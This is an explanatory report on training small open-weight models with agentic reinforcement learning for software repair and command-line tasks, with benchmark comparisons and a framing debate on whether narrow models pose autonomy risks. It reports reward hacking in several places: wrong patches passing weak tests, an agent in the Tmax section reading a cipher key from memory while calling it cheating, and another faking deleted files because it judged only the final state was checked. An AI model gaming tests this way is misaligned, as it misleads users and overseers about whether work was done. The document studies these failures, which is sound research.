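# Small open models trained by reinforcement learning for one kind of agent work, and whether dangerous autonomy needs general capability

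## How a small model is trained for one kind of agent work

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, searching the web or operating a browser. A check at the end of each attempt determines whether it succeeded, and the training adjusts the model to do more of what it did in its successes and less of what it did in its failures. Since 2025, universities and companies have applied the method to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have up to about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The result is a specialist, a model with further training for one domain of tasks. A general model is one that its developer built for broad use and that has had no extra training for the domain under test. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date.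 Some specialists now score as well on their own kind of work as general models many times their size.

Those scores bear on a safety dispute over whether harmful autonomous action requires a generally capable model or can be achieved cheaply with a narrow one. The blog post *My rough categorization of AI risk types* (2023) locates the danger in systems that are both general and agentic, and counts even extremely powerful agents as safe if their scope is very narrow. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on superintelligence, argues that an AI able to talk a resisting world leader out of their own views would almost certainly not be narrow. *Small models, big threats* (2026), by contrast, argues that models under 30 billion parameters carry significant security risks, and that rules designed around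 large amounts of computing power are not fully equipped to address them. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that loss of control depends on general AI, but that many other serious risks, including biological ones, do not.

### One bug and one attempt at it

*SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training software agents, defines a software repair task by a repository (the project's folder of code), a starting version of it, a problem statement such as a bug report, and the unit tests that a correct fix must pass. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. For example, suppose a function that should return the number of days in a month returns 28 for every February, even in leap years. A unit test for this bug could call the function for February 2024 and check that it returns 29.

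An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing a command or tool call, reading the result and deciding the next step. Given the bug report, it might list the files, open the one that handles dates, run the tests, see the failure, change a line, run the tests again and submit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from earlier reinforcement learning for language models, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and stops. An agent's actions change its surroundings, and it sees only part of them at any time, so in the example it cannot see the contents of files it has not yet opened.

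An environment consists of a task, the sandboxed software in which the agent attempts it, and the check that decides whether the agent succeeded. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe for command-line agents, packages each environment as a build file for a container (an isolated software system), written instructions, source files and unit tests. The program or model that decides success is called the verifier, and its verdict is converted into a number, the reward. In *SWE-World* the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses +1 and −1 instead. In both schemes, the reward is only as reliable as the tests. An agent that makes the function return 29 whenever the year is 2024 passes the one test above and receives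 the full reward without fixing the bug. Building environments that resist such shortcuts is a large part of the work.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and runs its actions. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) point out that the harness in effect determines which actions the model can take, so changing it between training and testing can cause failures that look like a weakness of the model. Ivison and colleagues found a large difference between harnesses when they tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, on a set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench Lite. Before they trained it, the model solved 49.4% of the tasks in their harness and 29.0% in another, OpenHands.

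### From base model to specialist

Training starts from a base model, usually a general one that can already hold a conversation and call tools. Many groups then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they record a stronger model doing the tasks, often keep only the successful recordings, and train the small model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning comes next, though some groups stop at SFT, which has done well on its own in software repair.

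In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied every training stage to a 4-billion-parameter model that operates live websites from screenshots. The teacher, a general 235-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family, attempted each candidate task four times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged which attempts had succeeded. The group kept the shortest successful attempt for each task and limited the number of tasks per website, which left 412 recordings across 70 websites. SFT on these recordings raised the small model's average success rate across three web benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%.

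The reinforcement learning then ran on about 2,200 further tasks. In each round, the model attempted each task in a batch several times, the judge scored the attempts, and an algorithm used the scores to adjust the model's parameters. The adjusted model then made the attempts for the next round. After about 54,000 rollouts, the average was 68.4%. In practice, reinforcement learning differs from SFT in where its data come from. Normann and colleagues note that a model that has only imitated a teacher has never practised getting out of situations the teacher did not get into. Rollouts, by contrast, contain the small model's own mistakes and sometimes its recoveries from them.

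More imitation is not always better. Ivison and colleagues tried SFT on a large mixture of recordings, many of them from older and weaker teachers. It raised an older model, Qwen 3 8B, from 7.3% to 16.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite, but lowered the newer Qwen 3.5 9B from 41.9% to 31.3%. They attribute the drop to the newer model already being strong, and they trained the Qwen 3.5 models with reinforcement learning directly. Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this, ending with a weaker model when they started from 1,900 recordings than when they started from 412. The larger set was also less carefully chosen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity.

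### What the update does with eight attempts

The algorithm in most of this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The standard method before it, PPO, needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an attempt could count as better or worse than expected. GRPO dispenses with the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i, the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

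A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R

where R_i is the reward of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

Suppose the model attempts the February bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the text of the two successes more probable and the text of the six failures less probable, weighting each attempt by its advantage. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

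If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. To avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero, implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or discard the group.

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
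| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the update from one group of attempts is exactly the standard deviation in the last column multiplied by a direction that leads away from the failures and towards the successes. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G for k passes in G attempts, so a group with equal numbers of passes and failures gets the most weight. The proof leaves out some refinements of the full algorithm, such as the cap on how far one update can move the model. Some researchers, including Ivison and colleagues and Normann and colleagues, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, which shifts weight from very hard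 and very easy tasks towards middling ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 toy tasks, the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

An agent usually receives its reward only at the end of an attempt, and Yang and colleagues apply the same advantage to everything the model wrote during that attempt. If a successful repair included ten minutes in the wrong file, that detour also gets +1.73. Only comparison over many groups separates the useful steps from the incidental ones, which is one reason the method needs so many rollouts.

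The base model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail yields no update. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, that chance is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, 10% for one it solves a quarter of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. For a task it never solves, the chance is 100%, however large the group. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no update at a group size of eight. Each of those problems has a single answer, so the figure is only a guide for agent work. Ivison and colleagues used groups of 32 on their own command-line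 tasks and estimate that their 9B model solved roughly 60% of the sampled tasks at least once.

SFT made the later reinforcement learning much more effective on hard tasks. When Yang and colleagues started from the model that had imitated the 412 recordings, success on one benchmark's hard tasks rose by 22.3 points during reinforcement learning. It rose by 2.3 points when they started from the base model, which improved mostly on easy and medium tasks. A short period of imitation had apparently enabled the model to occasionally solve tasks it had almost never solved before, so it had some successes to learn from during reinforcement learning.

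The other thing to adjust is the choice of tasks. *DAPO* (2025) popularised discarding uninformative groups and sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. The discarded attempts still cost money. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model on an easier collection, Endless Terminals, it solved so many of the tasks every time that by the end each step needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding with a fixed group size also biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty and drops the hard ones from which the model might have gained most. It proposes spending more attempts on those hard tasks. By the formula above, going from 8 attempts to 32 on a task the model solves one time in twenty cuts the chance of a wasted group from 66% to 19%. Tasks also get easier for the model as it trains, and it may always solve by the second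 week a task that split the group evenly in the first. Ivison and colleagues therefore generate tasks across a wide range of difficulty, from a few shell commands to workflows of 30 to 60.

### What "matches a much larger model" can mean

A claim that a specialist model matches a much larger one can rest on a comparison with the specialist's base model, a larger open general model, or current frontier models. Only the comparison with the base model measures what the training added.

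On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks, the 9B specialist of Ivison and colleagues scores 33.0%. Its base model scores 21.0% in the same harness, so training added 12 points. Both score higher than OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which is thirteen times their size and scores 18.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model with 685 billion parameters, scores 39.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scores 53.4%, 20 points above the specialist. The larger models' scores come from a public leaderboard and other harnesses, so comparing the specialist with them is less exact than comparing it with its base model.

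The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean two things, because the model routes each piece of text through only a few of its sub-networks. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the much smaller active count largely determines the computation per word. GPT-OSS-120B activates only about 5 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the 9B specialist that outperforms it.

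The web agent of Yang and colleagues does better. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, its base model scores 32.0%, the specialist 67.0%, and the 235-billion-parameter teacher 63.7%. With 300 tasks, the sampling error on each score is close to 3 points, so the specialist is at parity with its teacher, meaning that it scores within measurement error of a named larger model on the same test. That is a striking result for a 4-billion-parameter model. The specialist also scores above GPT-5's 57.7%, but this comparison with the frontier is weaker, because Yang and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper with a different set-up, and GPT-5 was about ten months old when their own paper appeared in June 2026. Each of the seven cases that follow is compared with its base model, a named larger model and the frontier, with the date given.

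## Repairing software

The standard test of software repair is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a message on the code-hosting site GitHub in which someone reports a bug or asks for a change. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository from before the maintainers resolved the issue. It has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and delete.

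*UTBoost* (2025), a study of how well the benchmark grades agents, describes the two kinds of unit test that decide whether an agent succeeds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' corrected version. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the agent's change. In the February example, a fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns 29 in a leap year, and a pass-to-pass test might check that April still has 30 days. The agent does not see the fail-to-pass tests, and as before, it gets credit only if every test passes.

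When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had 93 professional developers screen the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, citing contamination and flawed tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Developers of small agents still report scores on it.

Small differences in score mean little. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) evaluated 78 experimental set-ups three times each and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs of the same agent. Testing on 500 tasks adds a sampling error of about 2 points.

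Scores also depend on how many attempts they allow. A single-attempt score (Pass@1) is the share of tasks the agent solves in one try. Pass@16 counts a task as solved if any of 16 tries passes the hidden tests, so it is a ceiling that no user could reach without those tests. A best-of-16 score lies between the two: the agent writes 16 patches, and a selection procedure that cannot see the hidden tests picks one to submit.

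### DeepSWE-Preview

*DeepSWE* (2025) presents an agent that learned to repair software by reinforcement learning alone. Together AI, a cloud company, built it with the research team Agentica and released it in July 2025 as DeepSWE-Preview. They started with Qwen3-32B and trained it on 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym, a public collection of repair environments, leaving out any from the repositories that SWE-bench Verified uses. The agent could run shell commands, search, edit files and mark the task as finished.

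In each training step, the model attempted each of 64 tasks eight times, which required 512 containers at once. The reward was 1 if the patch passed a selection of both kinds of test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The run lasted 200 steps, or roughly 100,000 attempts, and took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

The single-attempt score rose from 23% to 42.2%, an average over 16 evaluation runs. At least one of 16 patches was correct for 71.0% of problems (Pass@16). The best-of-16 score was 59.0%, with the patch chosen by combining a model the developers had trained to tell correct patches from incorrect ones with another that wrote extra tests. The gain of about 17 points over a single attempt therefore comes from a larger system that makes 16 times as many attempts.

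Together AI claimed the lead among open models based on the 59% score. With one attempt per problem, Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, scored 46.6% in a different harness. The comparison included no frontier model. The 60.2% score of SWE-Swiss-32B, another specialist from 2025, also needs to be read with care because it depends on heavy sampling at test time. Shen and colleagues list the model at 45.0% without that sampling.

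The training recipe was also less robust than the main reported gain suggests. When the developers first trained the model to imitate recordings from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4, 100 iterations of reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Training on two other task collections brought little improvement, often because the model failed every attempt at a task.

### A larger model trained on its own successes

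In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius applied a similar method to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters. The model initially scored only 11.4%, mostly because it wrote commands in the wrong format.

The group ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. One round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these attempts, excluding steps with malformed commands, raised the score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.7%, and a further stage that used harder tasks and allowed longer attempts raised it to 39.0%. No stronger model supplied examples. The scores are for single attempts, averaged over ten runs. The final model solved 58.4% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10).

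Golubev and colleagues tested the larger models in the same harness as the specialist, which makes this a better comparison than most. The specialist was on par with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open model that scored 39.6%. It beat the original 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, run without its reasoning mode (25.8%), but lost to the July 2025 version (46.9%).

The two groups disagree about what to do with attempts that run out of time or steps. Together AI excluded them from the update, arguing that an agent sometimes produces a correct patch by luck and then keeps going, and that rewarding this eventually makes training collapse. Golubev and colleagues point out that in many such attempts the agent repeats itself in a loop, and that looping can become more common if training discards these attempts, because nothing then discourages it. They kept the attempts and deducted a penalty that grew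 with the number of steps.

### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

In the Nebius run, training the model to imitate its own successes added 9 points, and reinforcement learning added another 18.5. The trained model also solved more tasks in one attempt (39.0%) than the base model solved in ten (31.0%), so training did more than make occasional successes reliable. However, the base model's trouble with command formats probably lowered its ten-attempt score too, so part of the gain may come from learning the format rather than learning to repair software.

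A small model's score can depend heavily on the harness. Microsoft's *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 8.3% of the tasks in the R2E-Gym harness, where about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit, often without a submission. It solved 37.2% in a simpler harness with five tools, where any reply without a tool call ends the attempt. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, scored 66.5% in both. Together AI evaluated its agent in the R2E-Gym harness, so some of the rise from 23% to 42.2% may have come from Qwen3-32B learning to use that harness.

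Shen and colleagues pose a harder problem for the view that reinforcement learning is essential, because they did without it. Their SERA-32B uses the same base model as DeepSWE-Preview and learned only by imitation. To make the recordings, they gave a teacher model a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix some type of bug in it. The teacher changed the code and wrote up the change as a pull request, the note that accompanies a proposed edit. It then started afresh and tried to reproduce the change from the note alone. In place of unit tests, Shen and colleagues measured

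r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first patch and P₂ the set in the second. A value of 1 means that the second patch contains every line of the first.

SERA-32B, trained with the 357-billion-parameter general model GLM-4.6 as its teacher, scored 54.2% with a single attempt at each task, averaged over three runs. DeepSWE-Preview scored 12 points lower with the same limit on context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

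The value of r, which measures how closely the second patch matched the first, hardly mattered. In tests with up to 7,400 recordings, the student learned about as well from recordings in which the two patches had no line in common as from perfect matches. But removing the teacher's written reasoning cut the student's score from 41% to 23%, roughly the base model's score. The student seems to have learned how to work through a repository more than it learned particular correct fixes.

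Imitation is also cheaper than reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues estimate that SkyRL-Agent, an open reinforcement-learning system built on the same base model, took 4,601 processor-hours to train, or $9,202 at $2 an hour, and it scored 39.4%. A curve fitted to their own costs and scores suggests that imitation would reach that score for $352, which is 26 times less. They report that imitation was 9.6 times cheaper than DeepSWE-Preview, at $1,920 instead of $18,360. However, imitation requires a strong teacher model, and these figures exclude the cost of building one. SERA-32B also scored well below its teacher, GLM-4.6, with 49.5% against 60.8% at the shorter context length used to test both. Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve a model that has no better model to copy.

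More recent results are more favorable to reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, list a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained by imitation at 55.0%, while the versions trained by reinforcement learning in the FrogNano and Arctic-SWE projects reach 61.5% and 65.0%. Different teams built these with different harnesses and budgets, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that training a newer small model to imitate older teachers can make it worse.

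Reinforcement learning is also much more sensitive to bad grading than imitation was in the SERA experiments. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual checks. On nearly a third of them, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. They then trained the 4B model twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with stricter ones. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 updates.

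Imitating a teacher was enough to get a 32-billion-parameter model to 54%, and it was cheaper than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still produces a real gain when there is no teacher to imitate, and it looks like the better method for the newest small models.

### Specialists in a single repository

A model can specialize even further, in a single codebase. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues spent about $1,300 training Qwen3-32B on 8,000 recordings of a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), working in Django's code. On the Django tasks, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 52.2% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 51.2%. A model trained on 10,000 recordings from many repositories scored 45.6%, and one trained on 16,000 still scored below the Django specialist.

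The students' match with the teacher is less certain than their advantage over general training. Shen and colleagues class it as low-confidence because the error bars overlap. They also tried three ways of filtering the recordings and reported the best one for each repository. Without a filter, the Django student scored 49.9%, still close to the teacher. On Sympy, a mathematics library, the student led by 2 points with the best filter but trailed by 2 without one. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the student trailed by 6 points even with the best filter. With a context twice as long, the teacher led on all three repositories, by 58.6% to 56.6% on Django, though the students had trained only on the shorter context.

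*SWE-Spot* (Peng, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tried the same idea on a 4-billion-parameter model, again using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Within one repository, the teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explained the design of the code, filled in missing functions, repaired old bugs and wrote tests that exposed them. The training material came from before the end of 2020 and the test tasks from after it. The resulting expert solved 24.3% of Django issues, compared with 17.5% for the same base model trained on many repositories.

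The expert had evidently learned something about how Django's code works, not just where things are. Peng and colleagues checked this by telling the broadly trained model which files and functions needed changing. That raised its score only to 19.2%, and the same hint did not help the expert at all.

The Django expert's knowledge did not help it on matplotlib, a plotting library, where it solved 9.4% of issues, compared with 19.8% for a matplotlib expert and 11.5% for the broadly trained model. A single model trained on Django, matplotlib and Sympy together did slightly better than the separate experts on Django and Sympy, but on matplotlib it solved only 11.5%, the same as the broadly trained model. The percentages imply only 32 matplotlib tasks and 22 Sympy tasks, so neither the gain on Sympy nor the loss on matplotlib is well established. The Django comparison is firmer because it rests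 on 118 tasks.

This result is useful to a company that wants an agent for its own code. It is much weaker evidence that small models can match large ones at software repair in general, because the specialized model's advantage depends on its developers knowing in advance which code it will repair.

### Parity in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, FrogNano, a model with 4 billion parameters, could outscore all the 32-billion-parameter specialists described above. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 1,500 artificial tasks in real repositories. A larger model wrote each task, the current version of FrogNano attempted it several times, and the system revised the task if it was too easy or too hard. For most of the training, the target success rate was one half, where Bay and Yearick's result implies that a group of attempts counts most in training.

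Liu and colleagues, at the data company Snowflake and three universities, suggest that such elaborate task-writing is unnecessary. They trained the same base model on 3,606 unaltered tasks from R2E-Gym, the collection used for DeepSWE-Preview, and it scored 62.0%. Training ran on a single machine with eight processors. Most of their work went into making training stable. For example, they gave no reward to an attempt with a malformed command, even if the harness had repaired the command and the patch passed. With better tasks, the score rose to 65.0%.

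| Specialist | Date | Training | Base model, one attempt | Specialist, one attempt | Several attempts, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, 32B | July 2025 | RL | 23% | 42.2% | 59.0% (of 16) |
| Nebius, 72B | 2025 | SFT on own successes, RL | 11.4% | 39.0% | – |
| SWE-Swiss, 32B | 2025 | SFT, RL | – | 45.0% | 60.2% |
| SERA, 32B | January 2026 | SFT | 24.4% (shorter context) | 54.2% | – |
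| FrogNano, 4B | September 2026 | RL | 39.4% | 61.5% | 62.8% (of 3) |
| Arctic-SWE, 4B | October 2026 | RL | 47.4% | 65.0% | – |
| Arctic-SWE, 9B | October 2026 | RL | 56.2% | 65.7% | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the 4B Arctic-SWE model's score by 18 points, about the same as DeepSWE-Preview's 19-point gain. Most of the difference between their final scores comes from the base models. Qwen3.5-4B, run in a harness that suits it, scores higher before any special training than the finished DeepSWE-Preview. The latest figures are slightly inflated, because both groups used SWE-bench Verified to monitor training, and Liu and colleagues left out 17 tasks that their sandbox could not grade. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that both groups used only for testing, the two 4B models each score about 38%.

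The 4B Arctic-SWE model showed signs of a limit at its size. Its score peaked after 250 updates and fell 8.6 points over the next 200. When it was retested on tasks that it had mastered and was no longer trained on, its success rate had fallen from 95% to 85%. The 9B model, trained on the same tasks, showed almost no such decline. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain old skills while it learns new ones.

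Kim and colleagues say FrogNano matches year-old models of 32 to more than 100 billion parameters, which seems fair. FrogNano scores 5 points lower than MiniMax-M2.5, a larger model from 2026, in the same harness.

The best general models solve many more tasks than the small specialists. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and tested current models on the 642 that remained. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, solved 97.5%. The weakest model they tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Liu and colleagues report 70.2% for their 9B model and 59.7% for the 4B on a set they call Pro-v2. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ and the two sets may not be identical.

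Developers now compare their strongest coding models on harder tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% on this test for a coding model that the company trained from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.3%, and the general model Kimi K3.1 scores only 19.9%. Specialised training can therefore bring an open model close to the frontier in late 2026, but this one is large. Cognition also attributes much of the gain in coding to training for general intelligence and long tasks, which is nearly the opposite of narrow specialisation.

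## Working at the command line

Fixing bugs is one of many jobs people do in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. Others include configuring a server, training a text classifier, breaking a weak cipher and turning a folder of invoices into a table. The standard test of this wider range of work is Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute.

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests check the final state of the container, so an agent can reach it by any route.

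*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In one of them, the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected another, according to the release note for the corrected version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Across 19 agents, the corrections raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not directly comparable.

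Tmax is the most fully documented open recipe for training small command-line agents. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, published it in June 2026 with its tasks, code and models, and revised it in November.

### Composing tasks from nine choices

Because real command-line work rarely comes with an automatic check, Ivison and colleagues had a language model invent the tasks. A model asked for thousands of tasks tends to produce many similar ones, so a program first makes nine random choices for each task.

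| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 9 | security |
| Type of skill | 4–7 per domain | web security |
| Specific skills | 20–40 per domain, 3–5 used in each task | verifying files by checksum |
| User's role | 6–18 per domain | someone responding to a 3 a.m. alert |
| Programming language | 8 | Rust |
| Length | 4 | 30 to 60 commands |
| Kind of commands | 3 | shell commands, code and system services |
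| Material supplied | 7 | an audio recording |
| Form of the check | 5 | a numerical score above a threshold |

The last five choices alone allow 3,360 combinations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes the instructions, source files, tests and build file to fit the combination drawn. For example, the combination might include C, a long task, a compiled program with its labels removed, and a check on random inputs. The task could then be to work out what the compiled program computes and write a replacement. The check would run both programs on many random inputs and require identical outputs.

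The model in training reads only text, but it can handle recordings and images by running transcription or text-recognition software. Several kinds of check also have adjustable difficulty. For instance, an accuracy threshold can be raised or lowered without changing the rest of the task.

Some other groups have a strong model solve each task before they accept it. Ivison and colleagues check only that the container builds, because their training discards any task on which every attempt fails. This makes tasks cheaper to produce, but it lets impossible ones through. On a sample of the original tasks, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, solved 42% in one attempt and only 53% at least once in eight attempts. The small gain from seven more attempts suggests that some tasks are impossible rather than just hard, which the revised paper acknowledges.

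The recipe may not need a frontier model to write the tasks. Ivison and colleagues also report positive results when the model they were training, Qwen 3.5 9B, wrote its own tasks.

### Auditing and repairing the tests

For the revised version, Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inspect all 14,601 tasks. It found no problem with only 7.7% of them.

| Verdict | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
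|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer or tests visible in the starting files | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| No problem found | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other problems | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the tests or cleaned up the starting files. Ivison and colleagues kept the 12,440 repaired tasks and the 1,125 that were already sound, for a total of 13,565, and dropped the rest.

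A verdict of "too weak" means that a model inspected the task and judged that an agent could pass without fully completing it. The 76.4% therefore does not measure how often training rewarded failed attempts. Liu and colleagues' figure for software repair is lower, at nearly a third, but the evidence for it is firmer because they found wrong patches that earned the full reward. Some of the tasks counted as repaired may also still be faulty, because repaired tasks were not necessarily inspected again.

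The flawed tasks were still useful for training. In the June version, which used the unrepaired collection, the 9B model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 28.8%. Even a weak test can usually distinguish a nearly complete attempt from one that made no progress, which may be enough for the model to improve.

Ivison and colleagues lightly checked the trained 9B model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of an agent trying to satisfy the tests instead of the user. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analyzing its outputs but read the secret key from the program's memory instead. In its written reasoning, it called this cheating, then noted that the instructions did not forbid it. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand.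 It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues leave open whether their training encouraged this behavior.

### Keeping the training stable

As in most of this work, the reward depends only on the final tests. Each update uses 256 attempts, 32 at each of eight tasks. A full run of 500 updates therefore uses 128,000 attempts, not counting those in discarded groups.

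Most of the difficulty was in preventing collapse, a sudden and lasting fall in reward. In the June version, runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. One cause is that training uses two programs, one to run the model and produce attempts, and another to calculate the updates. Their arithmetic differs slightly, and the attempts may come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, the fragment of text that a model writes at each step.

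Ivison and colleagues deal with this by using DPPO, a variant of GRPO that masks (leaves out of the update) tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. The measure of disagreement is

D = |p_train − p_gen|

where p_gen is the probability that the generating program gave the token, and p_train the probability that the training program gives it. The limit is 0.1. If the first program gave a token a probability of 0.65 and the second gives it 0.50, D is 0.15 and the token has no effect on the update. Ivison and colleagues also run the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which greatly reduced the largest disagreements in Qwen 3.5.

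Training was also less prone to collapse with groups of 32 than with groups of 8 in early experiments that kept the total number of attempts per update the same. On long tasks, instability increased after about ten turns. It did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five turns.

Training the 9B model to imitate recordings from Qwen 3.6 27B did not help, even though the teacher was newer and stronger. The model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite appeared to fall from 41.9% to 35.5%, though the second figure has an error of 4.5 points. Ivison and colleagues therefore used only reinforcement learning for the Qwen 3.5 models. Training on the same recordings raised the older Qwen 3 8B's score from 7.3% to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.7%.

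### One base model, thirteen datasets

Papers on training data usually change the base model, the harness and the algorithm along with the data, so it is hard to tell which change raised the score. Ivison and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup fixed and trained Qwen 3.5 9B on each of 13 datasets. Twelve came from other groups, and they ranged from about 600 tasks to about 59,000.

The untrained model scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. After training, it scored between 15.9% and 29.6%, depending on the dataset. Ivison and colleagues conclude that no other dataset does better than theirs, although several were built with much more elaborate pipelines.

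Each score comes from three attempts at each of 88 tasks, which leaves a chance error of up to about 3 points. The 9-point gain from the best dataset is probably real, but the 5-point loss from the worst one and differences of a few points among the leading datasets could be noise. The error bars cover only repeated tests of the same trained model. Training again on the same data could give a different result, especially with a method so prone to collapse.

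It is also unclear why some datasets work better. Ivison and colleagues credit the difficulty and variety of their tasks, but the June version of the comparison, which covered seven datasets, only partly fits this explanation. Training on Tmax's tasks gave 28.8% and training on Endless Terminals gave 25.5%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. Yet Endless Terminals has a sixth as many tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash solves 92% of them at the first attempt. SWE-Smith, a collection of 59,000 software repair tasks, gave only 21.0%, but that run stopped after 100 updates because the model was already solving most of the tasks. Ivison and colleagues suggested in June that their data might have done well partly by keeping training stable.

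### Time limits and sandbox speed

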